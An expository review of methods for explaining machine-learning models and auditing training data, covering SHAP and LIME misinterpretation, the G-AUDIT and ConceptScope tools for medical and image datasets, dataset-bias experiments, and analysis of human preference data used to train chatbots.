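Many researchers treat explanations of models as findings about the world. The revised version of *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* examined 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% of them drew conclusions about the data. Its literature search runs to January 2026.

The survey counted papers that used model explanations to make claims about people, such as "peer influence raises downloads", even if they wrote only that an input was "associated with" the outcome. Some of these papers used SHAP scores to infer which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied. The survey didn't count papers that made claims only about the model, such as "peer influence raises the predicted chance that someone downloads the app".

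The practice was less common in leading journals, where 16.1% of 56 papers did it, compared with a calculated rate of about 54% among the other 125 papers.

The percentages are rough, but the practice is clearly common. The team stopped its first search once it had 150 suitable papers, so the sample is not random. Human coders worked alongside a language model, GPT-5.2, and a paper counted as a misuse only if GPT-5.2 gave it a severity of 4. But the printed instructions define a scale that ends at 3, so the actual threshold is unclear.

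### A contribution is not a slope

One misreading the paper describes is that a positive SHAP score shows that an input promotes the outcome, and a negative score that it suppresses it. This can be wrong even for a model that has learned the true formula exactly. In a linear model, an input's interventional SHAP score is its slope times the amount by which its value exceeds the average. Suppose customers' spending rises by exactly 3 points for each unit of income and 1 point for each unit of age, and a model has learned this formula. For a customer half a unit below the average income and two units above the average age, the SHAP scores are −1.5 for income and 2 for age. Income gets a negative score although its slope is positive, and age ranks first although its slope is only a third as large.

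Both SHAP scores correctly measure how far each of this customer's values moved the output from the average, and are wrong only as estimates of slopes.

If an input is spread symmetrically around its average, half of the cases lie below the average. The SHAP score then has the same sign as the slope in half of the cases, even for a perfect model. The same is true of a model that has learned the slope backwards, so the sign alone doesn't distinguish a good model from a bad one.

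Dividing each score by the input's distance from its average recovers the slopes, which are −1.5 / −0.5 = 3 for income and 2 / 2 = 1 for age. For a trained model, these are the slopes the model learned, which may differ from those in the true formula.

### Testing SHAP and LIME against known formulas

The simulations in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* avoid this problem by measuring changes in a score instead of its sign. The researchers move one input up and down by one, two and three standard deviations, and check whether its SHAP score and the true outcome change in the same direction. If the customer's income rises by one unit, the SHAP score for income rises by 3, from −1.5 to 1.5. The increase would be the same for a customer with any other starting income.

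To test the ranking, the researchers order the inputs by their average absolute SHAP score across cases. They then apply SHAP to the true formula, order the inputs the same way, and calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means the lists are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With five inputs, swapping the top two lowers it to 0.9. Swapping both the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth lowers it to 0.5.

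There were 81 datasets of 5,000 cases, one for each combination of four settings:

- 10, 20 or 30 inputs
- a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1 between two of the inputs
- 0, 5 or 10 squared terms in the formula
- 0, 5 or 10 interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another

For each dataset, the researchers trained several types of model and explained the most accurate one.

On average, SHAP and LIME both matched the true formulas well, and SHAP did better. But on some datasets, SHAP's ranking agreement fell as low as about 0.5, and LIME's score for direction also fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. An analyst with real data has no formula to check against, so they wouldn't know if their dataset was one of the bad cases.

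The test is easier than real use in some ways. The team averaged the direction scores over the five inputs with the largest explanation values, which are probably the easiest to get right. The labels contained little random noise, and at most one pair of inputs in each dataset was correlated by design. A lender's records are noisier and have many correlated inputs, so bad cases are likely to be more common in practice.

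The ranking test can also miss errors because it uses SHAP to define the right answer. In the suppressor example from the previous section, the label equals x1 − x2, although x2 alone has no association with the label. SHAP gives x2 a large score when applied to the true formula, so a model that reproduces the formula would pass the test perfectly. Someone who read its ranking as a list of attributes associated with the label would still be wrong about x2.

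The paper's demonstration shows how a ranking by SHAP score can mislead. The researchers simulated 5,000 app-store users and trained a model that predicted with 72% accuracy whether they would download an app. Peer influence had the largest average SHAP score, but in the formula printed in the appendix its weight is only 0.8, compared with −2.0 for privacy concern and 1.2 for technical skill, with all inputs on the same scale. Privacy concern and technical skill had a correlation of about 0.63 and opposite effects, which may have made their separate effects hard to learn.

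### Accuracy, correlation and disagreement between models

To measure how accuracy affects the scores, the team trained 12 models on each dataset, with accuracies spread between 0.70 and 0.90. SHAP's score for direction rose by an average of 0.104 for each 0.05 increase in accuracy. The other scores depended less on accuracy.

An accurate model can still give a misleading explanation, because other models may predict as well while relying on different inputs. For each dataset, the researchers took the ten best models, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy, and ranked the inputs by importance for each model. An input's highest and lowest ranks typically differed by about 10% of the number of inputs, or two places if there are 20 inputs. But in one dataset, the same input ranked first out of 20 for one model and eleventh for another.

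Correlation between inputs worsened explanations more than any other property of the data. When the correlation was 1, one input was an exact copy of another, so no amount of data could have shown how the formula divided the effect between them. Squared terms and interactions also worsened explanations, but by less. The number of inputs made almost no difference.

According to both the paper's main text and its appendix, the bad cases remained after averaging the explanations of the ten models. The paper is inconsistent about whether averaging helped SHAP recover the direction of effects. The main text reports that it did, but the appendix reports that it made this score significantly lower. Giving SHAP 2,000 background cases instead of 500 to draw the hidden inputs from made no significant difference.

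Better settings for LIME also have limited value. The paper proves that LIME recovers the slopes of a linear model if it uses enough altered copies of the input, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and LIME doesn't sort their values into bins. LIME's estimate is

û = (XᵀWX + I)⁻¹ XᵀWX β

where β contains the model's slopes, X the altered copies and W the weight of each copy. The term I comes from a penalty that shrinks the estimates towards zero. As the number of copies grows, XᵀWX grows with it while I stays the same, so the penalty stops mattering and û approaches β. But β is what the *model* learned. If the model has the wrong slopes, LIME will recover the wrong slopes more precisely.

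Comparing explanations across models turned out to be more useful than averaging them. For each dataset, the team measured how similarly the ten models ranked the inputs and how often they made the same predictions. It then correlated both kinds of agreement with how well the explanations matched the true formula:

| Method | What the models agree on | Correlation with correct direction | Correlation with correct ranking |
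|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Ranking of inputs | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Ranking of inputs | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Agreement on the ranking of inputs was a good sign that the ranking was right, but agreement on predictions was almost no help in judging that. An analyst can check whether rankings agree on real data without knowing the formula that generated the data. Agreement on the ranking is a much weaker sign that the direction of an effect is right.

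Agreement also can't reveal a fault that all the models learned from the same data. In the hiring example from the first section, human assessors gave women unfairly low ratings. Ten good models would agree on that pattern because it is in the ratings, even though it misrepresents the applicants.

### When a model supports a claim about the data

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, defend the use of models to learn about the world. They think problems arise when people confuse auditing a model with learning from it. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or standards, while a scientist who has already checked it wants to learn from it. An auditor may want to know what the model does with an impossible case, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, but the answer wouldn't help a scientist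 learn about the world.

Their proposal has five steps:

1. Write the question about the world as a mathematical quantity.
2. Check that the best possible model, together with knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, would determine the answer.
3. Define a calculation that gets the answer from that model.
4. Apply the calculation to the trained model and the available data.
5. Estimate how far off the result could be.

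They illustrate this with pupils in Portuguese schools. A researcher wants to know how maths grades go with grades in Portuguese, so the quantity is the average maths grade Y among pupils with a given Portuguese grade P. She has trained a neural network on all the pupils' attributes X, including P. A network trained to minimise squared error aims at m(X), the average maths grade of pupils with exactly those attributes. To get back to the question, she averages m(X) over pupils with the same Portuguese grade:

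E[Y | P] = E[ m(X) | P ]

The best possible network would therefore give the right answer. The calculation is also continuous, so a network close to the best one gives nearly the right answer.

The average has to be over realistic pupils, as in the conditional approach from the previous section. In the earlier example where the label and the model both equal x1, the label and the model's output both average 0.8 among cases with x2 = 1. The conditional average of the model's output therefore correctly describes how the label relates to x2, even though the model doesn't use x2. The interventional average is 0, which correctly describes how the model computes its output but not the relationship in the data.

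A trained model will usually be somewhat wrong. In the previous section's example of many good models, the label was the average of x1 and x2 plus noise. Among cases with x2 = 1, the average label is 0.9, which the best model matches, while f = x1 gives 0.8 and f = x2 gives 1. Freiesleben and colleagues call the gap between a model's average and the true average *model error*. They distinguish it from *estimation error*, which comes from averaging over a limited number of cases.

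In the school example, the network had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based on the Portuguese grade alone. The estimated maths grade rose with the Portuguese grade mainly between 8 and 17 on a 20-point scale. Few pupils had grades outside that range, and the confidence intervals there were wide, mostly because of model error. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) praises this attention to uncertainty and finds that work on interpretable models often neglects it. However, intervals that include model error depend on the training procedure being right on average over many possible training sets, and Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this.

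The researcher could also have answered her question without a network, by averaging the pupils' actual maths grades. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to calculate the same thing. They consider a model useful when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to measure or have not happened yet, because the model can estimate the missing outcomes.

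Freiesleben and colleagues also take a different view of accuracy from *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, which treats low accuracy as strong evidence that a model has failed to capture the data. They reply in effect that the inputs may contain little information about the outcome, in which case even the best model will predict badly. The app-store demonstration is an example, since according to its appendix the 72% accuracy is largely due to noise in the formula. The relevant measure is how close a model comes to the best achievable accuracy, which is usually unknown outside a simulation.

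Even the best model provides only associations. A researcher can use it to learn that pupils with better Portuguese grades tend to have better maths grades, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve their maths. Many business papers derive advice to managers from SHAP scores, but such advice requires knowing what an intervention would change. Freiesleben and colleagues allow some exceptions, such as when the inputs are causally independent of each other and cause the outcome.

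Whether an explanation describes the data also depends on the choice of measure. Ewald and colleagues note that the usual SHAP summary is calculated from a model's outputs, without the true labels. Suppose the label y has nothing to do with x1, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and a badly trained model outputs x1. SHAP attributes the output entirely to x1. The model's mean squared error is 2, and it is still 2 after we shuffle x1, so permutation importance is zero. Both results are correct, because the model relies on x1 even though x1 doesn't help to predict the label.

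Ewald and colleagues compared several measures that do use the labels. They used the simulation from the previous section in which permutation importance rated two irrelevant inputs, x1 and x2, as relevant. The simulation had 10,000 cases and five inputs. The label was x4 + x5 + x4 × x5 plus a little noise, and x3 was nearly the same as x4. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a linear model with interactions. Both models explained over 99% of the label's variance.

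LOCI, which trains a model on one input at a time, correctly found that x3, x4 and x5 were associated with the label. Permutation importance wrongly flagged x1 and x2 in the linear model. It also missed x3, presumably because the models relied on x4 instead. Both models were almost perfect, so the errors came from using a measure that didn't suit the question.

LOCO and conditional permutation importance, which test whether an input adds information to all the others, picked out x5. Ewald and colleagues count this as the complete answer. By their formula, however, x4 also adds about a hundredth as much information as x5, because x3 is not an exact copy of x4. To distinguish such a small effect from zero, an analyst needs a measure of uncertainty as well as a score. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents software for the programming language R that combines feature importance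 with statistical inference.

These conditions narrow the role of SHAP and LIME in research about data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* recommends using them to propose hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. It cites a restaurant study that used SHAP to find inputs that might matter for survival, then estimated their effects with a method designed for causal questions. An auditor who finds a high SHAP score for postcode in a lending model can likewise check how postcode relates to repayment in the loan records.

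## Auditing images and patient records before a model is trained

An auditor can also examine a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. This is fairly easy with loan records, because each attribute has its own column. A medical photograph has no column for the camera that took it, so the auditor has to find out whether the camera correlates with the diagnosis and whether a model could recognise the camera from the picture.

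*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a procedure for auditing data before a model is trained. It extends Data AUDIT, the method for screening medical images described in the first section, to text and tables. The researchers work at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. According to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), the journal npj Digital Medicine has since published the method.

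### How G-AUDIT scores an attribute

The auditor starts with the raw inputs, their labels and a list of recorded attributes. Some attributes describe the patient, such as age and sex, and others describe the data collection, such as the clinic, the year or the image height in pixels.

As in the first section, *utility* is the mutual information between an attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

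H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains when we know the attribute. The auditor can calculate this from the records without training a model. G-AUDIT scales the result so that 1 means the attribute fully determines the label. It also corrects for chance, because an attribute with many categories will partly match the labels by accident.

To estimate *detectability*, the auditor splits the dataset into several parts, trains a network on all but one of them to predict the attribute from the raw input, and applies the network to the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every case a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the attribute and these predictions.

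G-AUDIT trains one network on the malignant photographs and another on the benign ones, to stop them from predicting the attribute from signs of the disease. All of the first network's photographs are malignant, so signs of malignancy don't help it predict whether a ruler is present.

Separate networks are the right choice when the label affects the input, as a disease affects how skin looks. When the input affects the label, separate networks can introduce collider bias, as in the breakfast example from the section on mathematics. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths in a hospital where some patients die of wounds and others of disease. Among the patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, so a network trained only on these patients could seem to detect wounds from signs of disease. To avoid this, the auditor trains a single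 network on all the cases. The auditor therefore has to know, or assume, whether the label affects the input or the input affects the label.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both measures. A model can't use a ruler that has been cropped out, and it gains nothing by treating a visible one as a sign of cancer if rulers are equally common in both classes. High scores don't prove that an attribute is a shortcut, since a real symptom would also score high on both, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which attributes should matter.

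Pavlak and colleagues tested the two scores by planting artefacts in 7,387 skin photographs from the HAM10000 collection. In one test they added random noise, some of it too faint for people to see. Detectability stayed at 0.997 for moderately faint noise, fell to 0.05 when they made the noise five times fainter, and reached zero when they made it another ten times fainter.

In another test, the team combined several kinds of artefact with several strengths of association, and the method correctly identified 32 of the 36 combinations as visible. It missed only very light image compression, which barely affected the diagnostic models. Among artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones generally did more damage, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. These are good results for a screening method, though the team chose the artefacts and knew which photographs contained them.

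### Estimating the worst-case loss

A utility of 0.05 doesn't tell a hospital how badly a model could fail. G-AUDIT includes an optional calibration that converts utility into a possible loss of performance:

1. Give every case an artificial tag that matches its label, so that malignant cases have it and benign cases don't.
2. Flip the tag in a random share of cases, always less than half, to weaken the association.
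3. Make the tag easy to detect, for example as a watermark in a fixed position, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table.
4. Train a model to predict the label.
5. Test the model on cases with the same association, then on cases with the association reversed, where every benign case has the tag and no malignant case does.

The worst-case loss is the difference in AUC between the two tests. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random malignant case a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance. The auditor repeats the steps with different shares of flipped tags to plot loss against utility, and can then look up the loss for a real attribute.

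If half of the cases are malignant, flipping 20% of the tags reproduces the ruler example, with a utility of 0.28. Flipping 37% lowers the utility to about 0.05, but the tag still matches the label 63% of the time, so a model may learn to use it.

The reversed test is harsher than most real changes. The ruler model from the first section would be right half the time in a clinic that never uses rulers, but it would be wrong about every patient in the reversed test. When Pavlak and colleagues ran such a test with heavily compressed images, their models fell below chance as the association grew stronger. The artificial tag is also as easy to detect as possible, while a real attribute may be harder. Drenkow and colleagues therefore treat the loss in this test as an approximate upper bound on the loss from a real change.

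### Skin photographs, clinical notes and intensive-care records

The first dataset Drenkow and colleagues audited was ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin photographs. The task was to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
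| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the size of the image scored highest on both measures, well above the patient attributes that auditors usually check. Based on the calibration, the worst-case loss was about 0.2 AUC.

A photograph's height can reveal which camera or clinic it came from. ICT&health describes a dataset from two clinics, one of which mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer. The clinics used different cameras, so a model could learn to treat the camera as a sign of cancer. Year, height and width, which had the three top scores, may all reflect this one difference and so be a single shortcut.

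It is surprising that the original image size was detectable, because the researchers resized every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels before training the networks. The resized photographs must have kept some trace of the original size or of something correlated with it.

Mutual information with a correction for chance accounts for how well a network could do by guessing. Ordinary accuracy scores do not, and they would have given a different ranking. On F1, a common measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the network that predicted sex scored 0.736 and the one that predicted image width scored 0.510. Guessing works fairly well for sex, which has two categories, but less well for width, which has many.

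The zero for skin colour means that it has no measurable association with malignancy in these data. If a dataset contained very few photographs of dark skin, with the same share of malignant lesions as the photographs of light skin, the utility of skin colour would also be zero, but a model could still do badly on dark skin because it was trained on so few examples. G-AUDIT is designed to find shortcuts and can miss gaps in the sample, such as the shortage of images from India and China in ImageNet.

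The team also left out every image with a missing attribute, so if a clinic never recorded skin colour, the audit would include none of its photographs.

Rankings can differ between datasets for the same task. When Pavlak and colleagues audited the ordinary attributes of HAM10000, the source of the image ranked first, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink marks on the skin. They left out age, sex and body location because they are medically relevant to skin cancer. That is reasonable when looking for technical shortcuts, but an auditor concerned about unequal treatment of women would have included sex.

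The second audit covered 5,201 excerpts from clinical notes at Johns Hopkins. Each excerpt contains a word that may signal a doctor's bias, with ten words on either side. The models have to distinguish a sentence that casts doubt on what the patient said, such as one where the patient "claims" to have done something, from a harmless one about insurance claims. The three tasks cover doubts about a patient's credibility, remarks on whether patients follow medical advice, and descriptions of their appearance and behaviour.

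Medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in the tasks on following advice and on appearance. This agrees with earlier work on the same notes, which found that trained models probably encoded race and sex no more than would be expected from the link between those attributes and specialty.

Race and sex still matter here because specialty is a proxy for both. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that treats notes from these departments differently will also treat women and Black children differently, even if it never encodes race or sex separately. In the credibility task, none of the three attributes had much utility, but sex was more detectable than any attribute in the other tasks. The earlier work had also found that researchers could beat a baseline at recovering a demographic attribute from the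 models only for sex in this task.

The third audit used 34,386 patient records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. The task was to predict whether a patient would die, using 40 features such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and treatments. Many of the most detectable attributes recorded that a measurement was missing. For example, the table stored a missing temperature as a negative number, which any model could recognise. Missing tests can become a shortcut if hospitals with sicker patients also differ in which tests they order. In the calibration, some attributes had a worst-case loss of up to 0.2 AUC.

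### Why encoding is weaker evidence than use

Drenkow and colleagues also used the intensive-care records to compare detectability with what a trained model encodes. They trained a neural network to predict deaths, replaced its last layer with a probe, and trained only the probe to recover each attribute. Attributes that G-AUDIT scored as more detectable were generally easier for the probe to recover. The rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.92, depending on which of six model types estimated detectability.

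The agreement supports the detectability score but reveals little about which attributes the network relies on, because the network's original last layer may not use the information the probe detects. In tabular data, an attribute is often one of the inputs or easy to infer from them, so the probe will succeed unless the network has discarded that information. Drenkow and colleagues note that a probe can succeed even when the dataset is balanced, because a model may need some information about the attribute for its task.

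To test whether a model relies on the missing-temperature marker, we would have to change the marker and see whether the predicted risk changes. The calibration makes this kind of change, but only to an artificial tag, so the three audits don't show whether any model relies on the year, the specialty or the missing temperature. Drenkow and colleagues offer their rankings as hypotheses to check once a model exists.

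Even a test for encoding can raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML*, which presents software for finding shortcuts in the internal numbers of medical image models, compared twelve detection methods on artificial data. Three reported a shortcut where there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms, but a weak planted signal triggered only five, so this rule would miss it. On real chest X-rays, the numbers produced by one image model separated men from women almost completely. This is strong evidence that the model encodes sex, but not that a diagnosis based on those numbers depends on it.

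### Finding attributes that nobody recorded

G-AUDIT needs a list of attributes. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to compile the list from the images. It starts with CLIP, an image encoder that learned from pictures and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, which makes it possible to measure how well an image and a text match.

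CLIP divides an image into small patches and produces numbers for each one. Choi and Lim train the SAE on these numbers, using the images in ImageNet but not their class labels. GPT-4o then describes what the images that activate each feature most strongly have in common. These descriptions help people read the results but are not used in later calculations.

The next step is to decide which features define a class. For each feature, the method hides the parts of the image where it is active, then does the opposite and keeps only those parts. P is how well CLIP matches an image to the name of the class:

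Necessity = average of P(whole image) / P(image without the feature)

Sufficiency = average of P(only the feature) / P(whole image)

Suppose photographs of sea turtles have a match score of 0.30. Hiding the shell lowers the score to 0.20, and the shell alone scores 0.27, so the shell's necessity is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and its sufficiency is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9. Hiding the sand leaves the score at 0.30, and the sand alone scores 0.15, so the sand's necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is 0.5. The averages are 1.2 for the shell and 0.75 for the sand. Features whose average is far enough above the mean for the class become *target* concepts, and the rest become *context*.

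A context concept counts as a *bias* concept if its strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean of the class's context concepts. Sand is a plausible bias concept for leatherback turtles, since about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of them show them on a beach and only 15% show them underwater.

This rule will flag something in almost any dataset. Most of the SAE's features are close to zero in any one class, so a few will nearly always exceed the threshold. Choi and Lim report an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class, which partly reflects this choice of rule. The rule also treats each class separately. If three-quarters of the photographs in every class showed sand, it could flag sand in every class, even though sand would not help tell the classes apart. An auditor should therefore compare a flagged concept's frequency across classes before calling it a spurious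 correlation.

Choi and Lim tested the method on six datasets where people had already labelled objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions or actions. The SAE features reached an average F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.43 for BLIP-2, two models that captioned the images. The captions were often too general, for example mentioning a "pattern" where the label was "dotted". But Choi and Lim used labelled examples to pick the best SAE feature for each attribute and set its threshold. The result shows that a suitable feature usually exists, but an auditor without labels would still have to find it.

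The SAE was also better than the two captioning models at locating concepts within an image. On 2,000 images with 150 categories of object and scenery, it scored 0.399 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.302 and 0.098 for the captioning models. The SAE is still far from precise, which matters because sorting the concepts depends on hiding the right parts of the image.

A more direct test used datasets in which each class had a known spurious attribute, such as a background. For each attribute, each method picked the ten test images where the attribute seemed strongest, and its score was the share of those images that contained the attribute. ConceptScope and two earlier methods all scored 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA. On NICO++, a harder dataset, ConceptScope scored 73% to 74%, while the best earlier method scored 60% to 67%. Unlike the earlier methods, which look for a trained classifier's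 mistakes, ConceptScope needs no classifier for the dataset being audited.

Choi and Lim studied datasets without such labels and found that ImageNet's "necklace" pictures often show mannequins and that its "bridegroom" pictures are associated with East Asian settings. The ImageNet classifier described in the first section did worse on "bridegroom" pictures from Pakistan or India, which also suggests that the dataset covers the world's weddings unevenly. Neither finding establishes which details a classifier uses.

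Choi and Lim offer some evidence about trained models. They divided ImageNet's test images by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, then measured the accuracy of 34 models on each group. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower again when only the bias concept was strong, and lowest when both were weak. The drop between the first two groups is consistent with the models relying on the background. But a turtle photographed underwater may also be smaller or blurrier than one on a beach, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the sand.

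### Telling datasets apart

Training a classifier to identify which dataset an image came from can also reveal unrecorded differences. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced this experiment in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They reasoned that datasets should be hard to tell apart if they were all fair samples of the visual world. Their classifier used simple, hand-designed descriptions of images from 12 datasets and did far better than chance. According to *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022), Torralba and Efros attributed most of the difference to the datasets' different purposes, but some of it remained even when they isolated particular objects.

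In a related test from 2015, Model and Shamir looked for clues to the labels within a single dataset. They cut a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each image, as *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes. If a classifier can name the object from a patch that doesn't show it, something about how people took or processed the pictures reveals the label.

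Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the 2011 experiment with much larger collections of web images. They trained a neural network to tell which of three datasets (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from, using a million images from each. It was right for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters got 72.4%.

To check that the network wasn't just memorising images, the researchers drew several "datasets" at random from a single one. These had no real differences, and telling them apart became impossible as the number of images grew. The network must therefore have found patterns that distinguish the real datasets.

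Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets out of six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four are the only combinations with both DataComp and LAION, which come from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. This suggests that the networks tell datasets apart by where and how people gathered the images, and are less accurate when two datasets share a source.

The result doesn't show what the networks recognise. Liu and He argued that they recognise the content of the images, among other things, partly because what the networks learned also helped them classify objects. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think the networks mostly recognise image resolution. They point out that 20 experts who tried the original three-way task averaged 45.4%, far below the tiny network. If the datasets differed mainly in what their pictures show,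 people should have done better.

Saleknia and Sabokrou found that typical image size differs between the datasets. Resizing an image means calculating new pixels from the old ones, which leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size. Adding noise or changing the colours, as Liu and He had done to rule out superficial clues, doesn't remove these patterns. Classifiers could identify the dataset even for computer-generated images with no meaningful content. The same effect could explain why G-AUDIT's networks recovered the original height of resized skin photographs.

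To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, an image encoder trained to give similar numbers to differently cropped and resized versions of the same picture. They grouped the images by these numbers, without using the dataset labels, and found that the match between the groups and the datasets was close to chance.

This is good evidence that the 84.7% overstates the differences in content, but grouping can understate them. Suppose two datasets each contain equal numbers of indoor and outdoor scenes, and 10% of the images in one dataset show company logos. A method that sorts the images into two groups would probably separate indoor from outdoor scenes, so its groups would match the datasets no better than chance, even though the logos are a real difference. Saleknia and Sabokrou report that some difference in content remains, and its size probably lies between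 the two results.

Medical data can also contain signs of its source. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite research in which a classifier identified the source of brain scans with 71.5% accuracy. Adjusting the scans to make those from different sites more alike reduced the bias while preserving biological differences between people.

Whether such a difference becomes a shortcut depends on how it correlates with the labels. Suppose a team combines 500 skin photographs from a clinic where 80% of the lesions are malignant with 500 from a clinic where 20% are. Knowing the clinic then removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis, as much as the ruler did. If half of the lesions in each clinic were malignant, the clinic would have no utility, even if a network could identify it perfectly. Testing only whether a network can identify the dataset therefore measures detectability but not utility.

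### What an audit of the data can miss

G-AUDIT can score only recorded attributes. Its audit of ISIC 2019, for example, had no entry for rulers, whereas the HAM10000 records included them, and Pavlak and colleagues ranked them third. An auditor can go through the photographs and note rulers, but only after suspecting that they matter.

ConceptScope doesn't need records, but a person still has to recognise what each feature stands for. This is hard when the feature stands for traces of resizing rather than something visible, such as a beach. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite evidence that image encoders retain information about cameras and file compression, so an SAE could well have a feature for such a trace. GPT-4o would then be describing pictures with nothing visible in common, and might give the feature a misleading or unhelpful name.

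Scoring attributes one at a time also misses those that predict the diagnosis only in combination. Suppose two clinics use the same two types of camera. Clinic A uses the first type for malignant lesions and the second for benign ones, and clinic B does the opposite. If each clinic takes the same number of images with each type, neither the clinic nor the camera type has any utility alone, but together they determine the diagnosis. This has the same structure as the two-coin example in the section on mathematics.

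An auditor can treat each pair of attributes as a single attribute and score it the same way. But 40 attributes form 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, and many combinations will have too few cases for a reliable score. Faults in real data often interact. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, observe that clinical datasets often combine gaps in the sample, proxies, errors in the records and changes over time, while most methods for reducing bias address only one source.

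The network used to analyze the data can introduce errors too. ConceptScope uses CLIP to decide what is essential to a class. If CLIP has learned to associate sea turtles with beaches, a picture of sand alone will match "sea turtle" fairly well, which raises the sand's sufficiency. ConceptScope might then list sand as part of what defines a sea turtle, and the auditor would miss the bias. Choi and Lim acknowledge that the concepts are limited by what CLIP encodes, and the scores were lowest for emotions (0.55) and textures (0.57). For medical images, they recommend training the SAE on images from that field or using a more suitable encoder.

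Saleknia and Sabokrou also acknowledge that DINOv2 may not capture specialised content that was rare in its training images. G-AUDIT has a simpler version of this problem, since a low detectability score may only mean that the chosen network was too weak to find the attribute. The scores in the intensive-care audit varied with the type of model, and Drenkow and colleagues suggest using several models of different complexity before ruling out an attribute.

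## Auditing the text and human ratings that train language models

Text, like a photograph, doesn't come with labels for most of the attributes an auditor cares about, such as tone or style. The earliest audits of language data worked around this by hiding part of the input, much as Model and Shamir did when they used only blank patches of background from images.

In *natural language inference*, a common test of language understanding, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if a woman is talking to two men on a loading dock, it follows that at least three people are there. The label should not be predictable from the second sentence alone, but *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple classifier could often predict it using only the words and word pairs in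 that sentence. The classifier labelled far more cases correctly than it would have by always giving the most common label.

The clues probably came from how crowd workers wrote the sentences. They read a first sentence and wrote a second one to fit each label. If they often used "nobody" for contradictions, that word would reveal the label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and recommended it for all future dataset reports. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in sentences written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so the models may share writing habits.

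Like the ruler counts in the first section, a high score on such a test doesn't show that a trained model relies on the clues, and it doesn't identify them. To find the clues in short sentences, an auditor can list the most informative words. Long chatbot answers differ in ways that single words don't capture, so more recent audits use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the differences.

### Explaining how people choose between responses

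Developers train chatbots partly on human comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. They often train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick responses with some irrelevant quality, the chatbot may learn to produce it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, present a method for finding such qualities without guessing them in advance. It has three steps:

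1. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that reflect its content. The researchers subtract the numbers for response B from those for response A and train an SAE to rewrite the difference as 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
2. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another model then reads 300 new pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with its values.
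3. For each remaining feature, a regression estimates how it relates to the raters' choices:

P(A is chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts the sum into a probability. People often prefer longer responses, so without ℓ, any feature that is common in long responses would seem popular. Including ℓ holds the difference in length fixed, so β shows whether people prefer the response with more of the feature.

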